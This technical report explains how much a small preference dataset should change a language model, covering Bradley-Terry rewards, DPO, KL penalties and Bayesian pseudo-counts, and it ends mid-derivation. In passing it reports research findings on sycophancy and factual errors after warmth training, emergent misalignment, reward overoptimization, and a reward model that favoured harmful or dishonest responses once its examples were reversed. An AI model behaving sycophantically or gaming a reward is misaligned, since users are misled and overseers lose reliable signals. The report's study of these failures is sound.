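# How strongly a small preference dataset should move a capable model

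## What a preference dataset changes in a model

A preference dataset contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked by a person. Developers of large language models use these datasets to adjust how a model answers, including the tone and length of its answers and how readily it refuses. The datasets used for well-known models are large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022, and about a million pairs for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A team adapting a finished model to one particular use may have only a few hundred pairs, and has to decide how much they should change a model that already works.

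### From raw text to preferences

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text very well but answers questions rather badly. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy instead of answering.

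Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of that. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses by the same next-token method. But someone has to supply each good response, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to write an expert one. So a further stage of training uses comparisons.

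A comparison is a bare verdict with no scale attached. To get from verdicts to quantities, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score, its reward. The chance that response A beats response B is then the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a comparison can't show whether both answers were good or both were terrible. The formula also assumes that a single score per response can account for everyone's judgments, which is not true of most groups of people. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the formula mainly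 on the grounds that it gives a simple training objective.

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Developers train it so that the formula, applied to its scores, makes the observed verdicts probable. This is logistic regression on reward differences. Developers use the trained model to score responses that nobody has compared, but those scores are extrapolations from the pairs that people judged.

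The last step changes the language model itself, which researchers call a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model (the model before the update). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as the baseline. The updates are largest for pairs where the policy still favors the rejected response relative to that baseline.

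### Five hundred comparisons about tone

Suppose a developer has a capable assistant whose answers to medical questions are correct but brusque. The developer takes 500 medical questions and generates two answers to each, one brisk and one warmer, keeping the medical content as similar as possible. One rater per question chooses between them, and the warmer answer wins 350 times. The developer wants to change only the tone of medical answers. The diagnoses and warnings should stay the same, and so should the assistant's behaviour on unrelated tasks, such as helping with a spreadsheet.

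The standard account of how much to learn from evidence is Bayesian. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the results for all hypotheses sum to one, gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that aligning a language model fits this pattern, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

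Suppose only the first ten verdicts are in, and eight favour the warmer answer. One hypothesis is that raters choose the warmer answer 70% of the time, and the other is that they have no preference and choose it 50% of the time. The likelihood of those ten verdicts is 0.7⁸ × 0.3², about 0.0052, under the 70% hypothesis and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, under the 50% hypothesis. The verdicts therefore favour the 70% hypothesis by a factor of 5.3. A developer who began with even odds now gives that hypothesis a probability of 84%, while a sceptical developer who began at 10% reaches only 37%. They disagree only because they started with different odds. Once all 500 verdicts are in, 70% of which favour the warmer answer in the case, the factor exceeds 10¹⁷ and the starting odds hardly matter.

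That settles how far a belief should move. A separate quantity measures how far a model has moved, and the usual choice is KL divergence. Take one medical question and pretend that only two responses exist. The reference model gives the warm response half the time and the brisk one half the time, and the updated policy gives the warm one 90% of the time. For each response, take the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and average the results using the new probabilities:

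0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A smaller update that stops at 70% warm gives 0.082 nats, and no change gives zero. The order of the distributions also matters, and swapping the old and new ones in the 90% example gives 0.511 nats. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. If the update had gone wrong and produced the brisk response 90% of the time, the result would still be 0.368 nats.

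### An estimate, a policy and everything else

A small preference dataset, such as 500 comparisons, can change three things: the estimate of what people want, the policy's responses to the prompts that people judged, and the model's behaviour everywhere else. The right amount of change is different for each.

Five hundred comparisons are enough to estimate the overall preference fairly well, provided that the verdicts are independent and the raters resemble the eventual users. The warmer answers won 350 of the 500, a share of 70% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which puts them ahead by about 0.85 in Bradley-Terry terms. Estimates for narrower questions are much less precise. If ten of the 500 prompts concern a terminal diagnosis and the warmer answer wins seven of those, the standard error for that group is over 14 points, and the developer knows almost nothing about how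 people want to hear such a diagnosis.

Even a good estimate of what raters prefer doesn't settle what the policy should do. If 70% of raters prefer the warmer answer, one can defend making the assistant warm 70% of the time or always. In practice, a training setting often determines the outcome without anyone having considered the question. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives what a perfectly trained policy would do. The result depends on the KL coefficient, which is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model is split evenly between the two answers, the same 70% estimate produces a policy that is warm 70% of the time with a coefficient of 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with a coefficient of 0.1.

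Real training can move a model far less than perfect training would. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still move the policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The speed of training depends on how far apart the scores are, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. Their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters support this result.

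Chen and colleagues found a similar shortfall in finished models. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested gave the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. One of them, Zephyr-7B-DPO, scored 54% after an adjustment for length, where ideal training at a middling setting would have reached 98%. Chen and colleagues trace the gap to DPO's difficulty, even on the training data, in reversing pairs that the reference model orders wrongly. They don't recommend the score as a measure of quality, and they found that once a model has moved far from its reference, a higher score goes with fewer wins in head-to-head comparisons of its answers. Still, the results show that including a preference in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to rank the responses that way.

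DPO can also make a model more likely to give responses that no label favored. It widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which can happen while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment* by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. At the worst point in training, averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" had dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop came mostly from pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations in the model, and filtering those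 pairs out prevented it. The tone dataset is at risk of the same problem because the developer deliberately made the two answers in each pair match in everything but warmth.

Training on a preference dataset also changes the model's behaviour on prompts that nobody judged, because the same parameters produce every answer. A training step on a question about a rash also shifts the answer to a question about a spreadsheet by some amount. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), the influence of one example on another depends mainly on how similar the two examples are and how strong the push is. The strength of the push depends on the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target. Similarity here means similarity inside the network, which may not match people's sense of which questions belong together.

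*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports the closest real experiment to the tone case, though it used supervised fine-tuning, not preference comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts, and trained five models on the result for two passes. The warm models made more factual mistakes, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by an average of 7.4 points across four tests. When the user had stated a false belief, the rise was 11 points. These averages are lower than the 10 to 30 points in the abstract and are probably safer to use.

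Fine-tuning itself does not seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models did between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the originals. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. A developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong.

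Training on 500 comparisons about tone may not have the same effect. The warm models learned to imitate several thousand full responses, and comparisons train a model differently. Some rewrites may also have softened the facts along with the tone, since the check on them covered a random sample of only 50 messages. Still, training on manner clearly affected how the models handled facts, and much stranger spillovers exist, including emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour. The developer here wants to change only tone, and none of the 500 comparisons measures whether anything else has changed.

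### Two opposite errors

The developer can err by ignoring real evidence. A split of 350 to 150 is about nine standard deviations from the even split expected if raters were indifferent, so an update that leaves the assistant just as brusque wastes good information. This could result from a heavy penalty on changes to the model, a very short training run, or a reward model that scores warm and brisk answers almost alike.

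The opposite error is to learn something from the data that the developer never meant to teach, and the simplest example is noise. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference labels are people's judgements under particular instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Because the tone dataset has one rater per question, the developer can't tell whether everyone prefers warmth on a given question or only 60% do. As Chen and colleagues note, a single person's verdict is not a unanimous preference, yet a method that treats it as one will push the probability ratio between the two answers towards infinity. A policy that fits every label would learn to be brisk on 150 questions, in many cases because of who happened to be rating that day. In other cases the raters may have been right, since someone asking what to do about a severe allergic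 reaction probably does want the short answer. With one label per question, the developer can't tell these cases apart.

An unintended lesson is harder to remove than noise. The warmer answers may also be longer, vaguer about bad news, or quicker to agree with what the patient already believes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may do something similar with warmth. If warmth and agreement always occur together in the 500 pairs, the verdicts fit "be kind" and "tell patients they are right" equally well. Another 500 pairs collected the same way would reduce the noise but would not resolve that ambiguity.

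## Conjugate priors and prior strength counted in examples

In the ten-verdict example, the developer weighed only two hypotheses about how often raters choose the warmer answer. The true share could be anything from 0 to 100%, so a realistic prior has to spread its probability over that whole range. Conjugate priors keep the calculation easy. A prior is conjugate to a type of data if the posterior always belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, so new data change only a few numbers. In the most useful cases, those numbers are counts of examples.

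### Adding imaginary verdicts to real ones

The beta distribution is the conjugate prior for yes-or-no data. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where p is the unknown share of successes. If k of n trials succeed, the likelihood is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the prior density by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model.

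The numbers a and b therefore work like successes and failures that someone saw before the data arrived. Their total, n₀ = a + b, is the prior's pseudo-count, and the posterior mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = n₀/(n₀ + n) × prior mean + n/(n₀ + n) × observed share

Suppose a developer believes that users accept an assistant's answers 90% of the time, and then sees 3 acceptances in 10 new trials. If the belief is worth 20 observations, the prior is Beta(18, 2), the posterior is Beta(21, 9), and the new estimate is 21/30, or 0.70. If the same belief is worth 200 observations, the same 10 trials lower the estimate only to 183/210, or 0.87.

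How much a prior matters also depends on how finely the developer divides the data. In the tone case, a prior centred on 50% and worth 20 verdicts lowers the estimate from the full dataset, 350 wins in 500, only from 70% to 69%. For the ten questions about a terminal diagnosis, where the warmer answer won seven times, the same prior lowers the estimate from 70% to 57%.

The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta to more than two outcomes, such as "warmer is better", "brisker is better" and "no difference". It has one pseudo-count per outcome, and real counts add to them. Pseudo-counts of 8, 8 and 4 make a prior worth 20 verdicts. After 100 real verdicts split 60, 25 and 15, the totals are 68, 33 and 19, and the estimate for "warmer" is 68/120, or 57%. (One form of KL penalty acts exactly like a Dirichlet prior centred on the reference model, though preference training usually applies the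 other form.)

Gaussian measurements work in much the same way. If the noise in each measurement has a known variance, the prior's pseudo-count is that variance divided by the prior's variance. Suppose ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and the developer's prior for the average rating has a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior is then worth 4/0.25 = 16 ratings, and the same weighted average applies.

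### What a comparison is worth

The n in these formulas is the number of accurate, independent observations. Preference labels are often neither accurate nor independent, so using the raw number of labels overstates the strength of the evidence.

Suppose one answer in each pair really is better and annotators err independently at the same rate e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 72%, assumed here for illustration, gives an e of about 17%. When either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a verdict with that error rate carries about 0.35 bits of information, compared with one bit for a perfectly reliable verdict.

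Random errors also pull the observed share towards 50%. If 70% of the 500 tone verdicts favour warmth and 17% of verdicts are mistakes, the warmer answer is actually better on about 80% of the questions. Even if the developer knows the error rate exactly, the 500 verdicts give an estimate of that 80% only as precise as 167 error-free verdicts would.

All this assumes that one answer is better. If the disagreement is a matter of taste, "correcting" the verdicts would erase the minority view, and an agreement rate alone can't show whether the disagreement comes from taste or error.

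Raters also differ in their error rates. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a hidden variable to each comparison for whether the verdict followed the Bradley-Terry model, and estimates a separate quality for each rater. A developer needs several comparisons from each rater to estimate that quality.

But collecting many comparisons from each person creates another problem, because one person's verdicts resemble each other. Someone who dislikes effusive answers will dislike them across many questions. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the raw count by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. The result is the equivalent number of independent observations.

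Suppose five people make 40 comparisons each, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 200 comparisons are worth about 41 independent ones. More comparisons from the same five people would add little, since the equivalent number can never exceed 5/0.1 = 50. If 50 people made four comparisons each, the 200 comparisons would be worth about 154 independent ones.

The correction also makes the update smaller. With a prior centred on 50% and worth 20 verdicts, a 70% share among 200 independent comparisons gives an estimate of 68%. If those comparisons are worth only 41 independent ones, the estimate is 63%. The standard error of 2 percentage points for the 500 tone verdicts also assumed independence. If ten people supplied 50 verdicts each with the same correlation, the standard error would be 5 points.

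### Why rewards are harder

The Bradley-Terry model has no simple conjugate prior on rewards. If every comparison were between the same two responses, a beta prior on the first one's chance of winning would be enough. But preference datasets contain many different responses, and each needs a reward. If A beats B and B beats C, the reward of B appears in two separate logistic factors. A Gaussian prior multiplied by logistic factors is no longer Gaussian, and every new pair adds a factor that doesn't merge with the others. A prior built from imaginary comparisons would keep the posterior in the same family, but that family has no simple formula for its mean or spread.

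One way around this is to add hidden variables to the model. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) treats each comparison as a race in which each competitor arrives at a random time and the earlier one wins. The update is easy again once the arrival times are known, so an algorithm can alternate between estimating the times and updating the strengths. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* (2022) uses a different hidden variable that allows a correlated Gaussian prior, so a comparison involving one area also provides evidence about related areas.

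A more common approach is to keep the Gaussian prior and approximate the posterior. The Gaussian is a reasonable choice of prior. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) tested several priors against a set of requirements, one of which was that removing a team from a league shouldn't change the prior for the rest. A Gaussian on the logarithm of each team's strength (the reward, in this report's terms) was one of two that met them all. To approximate the posterior, the Laplace approximation finds its peak and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature there.

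The warm answer won seven of the ten comparisons on terminal diagnoses. Let d be its reward minus the brisk answer's, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior peaks where 7 − 10 × P − d = 0, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the warm answer wins given d. The solution is d = 0.58, which corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and the curvature there gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.55. Adding four imaginary verdicts to the ten real ones, two for each answer, would give nearly the same estimated chance of winning, 9/14.

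Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, extended the idea to responses that nobody has compared. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, in this case the function that assigns each item a score. The prior assumes that similar items have similar scores, and a formula called a kernel defines similarity. A judgment about one item therefore changes the estimated scores of similar items a lot and those of dissimilar items very little. Chu and Ghahramani used a Gaussian curve in place of the logistic one, applied the Laplace approximation, and chose the kernel's width and the noise level that made the observed preferences most probable. The data therefore partly determine how far the effect of each judgment spreads, but the developer still has to choose the kind of kernel. The method also assumes one score per item. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences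 with Gaussian Processes* later dropped that assumption to allow for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined a prior over reward functions with an expert's observed actions, rather than comparisons, to get a probability distribution over the rewards the expert might be pursuing. The distribution matters because many different rewards can explain the same few actions.

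A language model has too many parameters for a full calculation of this kind. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, limited it to a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. They trained the reward model as usual, then used a Gaussian prior centred on zero and a Laplace approximation to estimate how uncertain each reward was. An adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the model unchanged, so this prior is centred on the unadapted model.

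They tested the method against overoptimization, in which pursuing a learned reward too far lowers the true quality. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judgement, labelled the training data for a 70-million-parameter reward model. The small model then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With ordinary rewards, the large model's scores for the chosen responses rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward considerably reduced this decline. Because the labels were synthetic and the reward model was tiny, the result supports the idea but is weaker evidence of how much it would help a current model.

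The penalty for uncertainty does not follow from Bayes' rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that under one standard way of turning rewards into probabilities, averaging over the uncertainty raises the effective reward. If a response is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 2 and the KL coefficient is 1, its effective reward is ln((e⁰ + e²)/2), or 1.43, while a response certain to have a reward of 1 gets 1. A policy trained that way would favour the uncertain response. Subtracting for uncertainty is a choice to be cautious, which the developer has to justify on other grounds, such as the danger of overoptimization.

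### How many examples is a prior worth?

A Gaussian prior on d with standard deviation 1 is equivalent to four comparisons only when the two answers are evenly matched. If one answer wins 95% of the time, the developer learns much less about the reward difference from each verdict, and it takes about 21 comparisons to match the same prior.

Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, gave a general method for such cases. They take a very vague prior with the same mean as the real one and update it with m imaginary observations. The effective sample size is the m at which the resulting posterior has the same curvature as the real prior, measured at the prior mean. For a Beta(3, 7) prior this gives the expected 10. They stress that the effective sample size depends on both the prior and the likelihood, so the same prior can have different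 sizes with different kinds of data.

A single effective sample size can also hide large differences between parts of a prior. One of their examples is a cancer trial that combines two drugs. Doctors knew a lot about each drug alone and almost nothing about the combination, and the prior they supplied reflected this. Its effective sample size was 1.5 overall, but 547 and 757 for the parts describing each drug alone and 0.01 for the interaction. A 60-patient trial would overwhelm the prior as a whole but barely move the parts about single drugs, which in this case was what the doctors wanted.

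In another example, Morita and colleagues squared a prior with an effective sample size of 2.3 patients, which doubled that size to 4.6. Raising a prior to a power multiplies its effective sample size, and raising the likelihood to a power (which gives a tempered posterior) rescales the data in the same way.

Outside the conjugate cases, different methods can give different effective sample sizes for the same prior. In *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) examined a Student-t prior, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. It was worth 33 observations by one established method and 133 by that of Morita and colleagues. To choose between methods, Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed testing whether the expected effective sample size after N further observations equals the original plus N. The established methods failed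 this test, and a new one that passed put the prior at 67 observations. That figure is an average, because a heavy-tailed prior has less influence the further the data are from it.

### Priors and data that contradict each other

Beta priors don't lose influence in this way, and the weighted average gives a tidy answer even when the prior and the data are incompatible. For example, the estimate of 0.70 that came from a prior mean of 0.9 and 3 successes in 10 trials fits neither source. The prior gave a share of 0.70 or lower a probability of about 1%, and if the true share were 0.70, three or fewer successes in ten trials would also happen about 1% of the time.

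Evans and Moshonov proposed a check for this in 2006, and *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) still uses it. The developer uses the prior to calculate the probability of every possible result, then adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the one that occurred. For three successes in ten, the total is about 0.0005, or 1 in 1,800, under the prior worth 20 observations and about 0.00002 under the prior worth 200. The stronger prior conflicts more sharply with the data but moves less in response, so a developer should run the check before trusting the average.

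A check can fail because the old belief is wrong or because the ten trials came from unusual users, and the failure doesn't show which. If the belief is wrong, one remedy is to reduce its pseudo-count, as *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) does for a Dirichlet prior. But a uniform prior makes every result equally probable and so can never fail, so anyone can pass the check by weakening the prior enough. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that spreading a prior out just to avoid a conflict introduces bias. There is also no agreed method for checking. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) instead measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and tests whether a move that large was likely under the prior.

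### Why nobody can read a pseudo-count off a network

A beta prior has a mean and a strength, and a language model's output probability gives only the mean. Suppose an assistant gives a warm answer rather than a brisk one 90% of the time. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(900, 100) both have that mean, but ten verdicts for the brisk answer should lower the estimate to 45% under the first prior and only to 89% under the second.

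No weight in the network records the prior's strength, meaning how many examples support a particular behaviour. The size of the pretraining data doesn't reveal it either, because hardly any of those trillions of tokens concern how to talk to a patient, and nobody knows how many tokens equal one preference comparison. The strength probably also varies from question to question, as it did between the parts of the cancer-trial prior.

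A developer could try to measure a model's pseudo-count by experiment. If ten verdicts, three of them favorable, moved the model's estimate from 0.90 to 0.70, the weighted-average formula would give a pseudo-count of 20. But doubling the learning rate would move the model further and give a smaller pseudo-count for the same starting weights, so the measurement reflects the training procedure as much as what the model had already learned.

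What researchers can do is estimate uncertainty for part of a network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods, and the one closest to a conjugate prior puts a Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed language model. The fixed model turns each response into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. With a Gaussian prior of precision λ on those weights, the precision after training is

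H = Σ w × (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected responses, and w is largest, at 0.25, when the model finds the pair hard to call. The first term grows with the data and λ stays put, so λ plays the part of a pseudo-count. Each comparison adds information only in the direction in which its two responses differ. If the tone pairs really differed only in warmth, 500 of them would make the model confident about warmth and leave it as uncertain as before about everything else.

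In practice, *RewardUQ* drops w to save computation, so λ corresponds only loosely to a number of comparisons. The language model underneath is fixed and contributes no uncertainty. The other methods either train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, or switch off random parts of one network and measure how much its rewards vary. The linear layer did best in most settings but lost to a set of small networks on one of the three training datasets, and the choice of starting model made more difference than the choice of method. The smallest of those datasets had about 62,000 pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which method a developer with 500 pairs should use.

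Many applications don't need a count. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) judges methods by their errors on the half of the test examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. A method can do well on that test by ranking examples correctly, even if its uncertainties are all ten times too small. A correct ranking would be enough to decide which pairs to send to a human, but not to decide how far 500 comparisons should move a model.

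In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a network to produce a pseudo-count. Their reward model reads a few example comparisons along with a new pair, and outputs both the probability that the first response wins and a total count, which together define a beta distribution. Training rewards the model for predicting the observed verdict and penalises it for moving away from a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior. They proved that, for a single comparison considered alone, the best total count is 2 + 1/λ, where λ here is the weight on that penalty.

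The developer therefore sets the count. Hong and colleagues divide a base weight of 0.1 by the number of examples. With one example, the ideal count is 12 and the ideal prediction is 11/12, or 92%. With eight examples, the ideal count is 82 and the ideal prediction is 99%. The formula has no term for noise or correlation, so eight examples from one person get the same count as one example from each of eight people.

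The penalty still made the model's confidence more accurate. In one test, Hong and colleagues reversed a known fraction of the example verdicts and checked how closely the model's choices on new pairs matched that fraction. With 32 examples, the average gap was 25 percentage points without the penalty, 14 with a fixed penalty and 10 with one that weakened as examples accumulated. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model given the same kind of examples had a gap of 26 points, so the improvement came from the pull towards the prior rather than the beta distribution. With only four examples, the gap was smaller with the fixed penalty (20 points) than with the weakening one (24 points).

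The gain in accuracy is less impressive. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but a conventional reward model scored 70.2% without any. The examples also changed the model's standards very easily. When Hong and colleagues reversed all the example verdicts on tests of safety and helpfulness, the model's judgments matched the reversed preference with up to 89% accuracy, even where that meant favouring the more harmful or dishonest response.

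## The KL coefficient and what it leaves out

Developers who train a language model on preferences rarely specify a pseudo-count. They usually restrain the model with a KL penalty, weighted by the KL coefficient, β. In most training runs, β is the closest thing to a prior strength. But β does not depend on how many judgements the developer collected, and the main purpose of a prior strength is to take that number into account.

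### The best policy under the penalty

For each prompt, reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, E is the average over responses drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL term is the divergence from the policy to the reference model, as in the earlier calculation that gave 0.368 nats.

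The best policy has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Written in terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

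The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. (The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same rearrangement.)

If the reference model gives a response 10% of the time, and that response has a reward 1 higher than every alternative, its odds start at 1 to 9 and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/β). Its probability rises to 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. The corresponding KL divergences from the reference model are 0.07, 0.41 and 2.30 nats. A reward difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the response, so β = 0.1 turns a fairly mild preference into near certainty.

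If two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reward in the tone case depended only on warmth, and the reference model was 20 times as likely to give a warm answer with the right diagnosis as a warm answer with a wrong one. The optimal policy would keep that factor of 20. If accuracy fell anyway, either the reward depended on something besides warmth or training didn't reach the optimum.

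Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers don't all scale rewards the same way, so a value of β copied from one project to another may have quite a different effect. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the reference model's outputs had a variance of 1. With this rescaling, mild and strong preference datasets have rewards of the same size, and the same β moves the model about equally far on either.

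The penalty also covers only the prompts used in training. If a developer trains on medical questions, the penalty applies to movement on those questions but not on spreadsheet tasks. Any limit on changes elsewhere, including emergent misalignment, comes indirectly through the shared parameters.

### The reference model as a prior

The formula for π* looks like Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that it should be read that way. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, a search among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

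The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty exists. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone produced less fluent and more repetitive text. They also use the Bayesian reading to separate two ways a developer can fail, which are defining the wrong posterior and approximating the right one badly.

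They acknowledge that the reading gives "limited guidance" on choices such as hyperparameters, which include β. They also acknowledge that it does not explain a pattern other researchers had found, in which reward rises during training roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

I would add that "prior" has a slightly odd meaning here.

The reference model's probabilities describe which response the model will give, but the developer is uncertain about what people want. If a reference model gives the warm answer 90% of the time, that doesn't make anyone 90% sure that warmth is better.

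### Ten verdicts or a thousand

Suppose raters compare the same two answers ten times and the warm one wins seven. The Bradley-Terry model fits this best with a reward gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85. The best-fitting gap is the same if the warm answer wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons. Because the developer chose β beforehand, the formula for π* gives the same policy in both cases. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, that policy, which Chen and colleagues derived, gives the warm answer 70% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1.

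Seven wins in ten is much weaker evidence of a preference than 700 in 1,000. Raters with no preference would produce seven or more wins in ten about 17% of the time, while 700 in 1,000 is more than 12 standard deviations from an even split. An ordinary posterior reflects this difference because its likelihood has one factor for every verdict, whereas the term exp(r/β) is a single factor no matter how many verdicts were used to estimate r.

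A developer can account for sample size earlier, when estimating the reward. The prior described above, worth 20 verdicts, lowers the estimate to 57% after seven wins in ten, but leaves it at about 70% after 700 in 1,000. At β = 1 the resulting policies are warm 57% and 70% of the time, which is a sensible difference. At β = 0.1 they are warm 94% and 99.97% of the time, because a low coefficient magnifies even a cautious estimate and undoes most of the caution.

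A penalty in the other direction, from the reference model to the policy, behaves much more like a prior with a pseudo-count. Suppose the developer has n example responses to one prompt and trains by imitation, so this is supervised fine-tuning and not learning from comparisons. The loss is the average cross-entropy plus a penalty with weight λ:

L(π) = −(1/n) × Σ ln π(yᵢ) + λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

If response k appears n_k times in the data, then apart from a constant the loss equals

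−Σ [n_k/n + λ × π_ref(k)] × ln π(k)

The best probabilities are proportional to the terms in square brackets. Scaling them to sum to one, and multiplying top and bottom by n, gives

π(k) = (n_k + λn × π_ref(k)) / (n + λn)

This is the posterior mean under a Dirichlet prior centred on the reference model, with a pseudo-count of λn, so if λ is fixed, the prior grows with the data. With λ = 2 and an evenly split reference model, seven warm examples in ten give a policy that is warm 57% of the time. So do 700 in 1,000, because the pseudo-count rises from 20 to 2,000. To keep the pseudo-count fixed at n₀, the developer has to set λ = n₀/n. For a pseudo-count of 20, λ is 2 with ten examples and 0.02 with 1,000, and the policy trained on the 1,000 examples is then warm 70% of the time.

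The result is exact only when the policy can assign the responses any probabilities. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so λn is at best a rough count. The dependence on n still matters because a developer who keeps λ fixed while collecting more data strengthens the prior at the same rate.

### When every rater agrees

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by running the formula for π* backwards. Solving it for the reward gives the step that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the reparameterization trick:

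r(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

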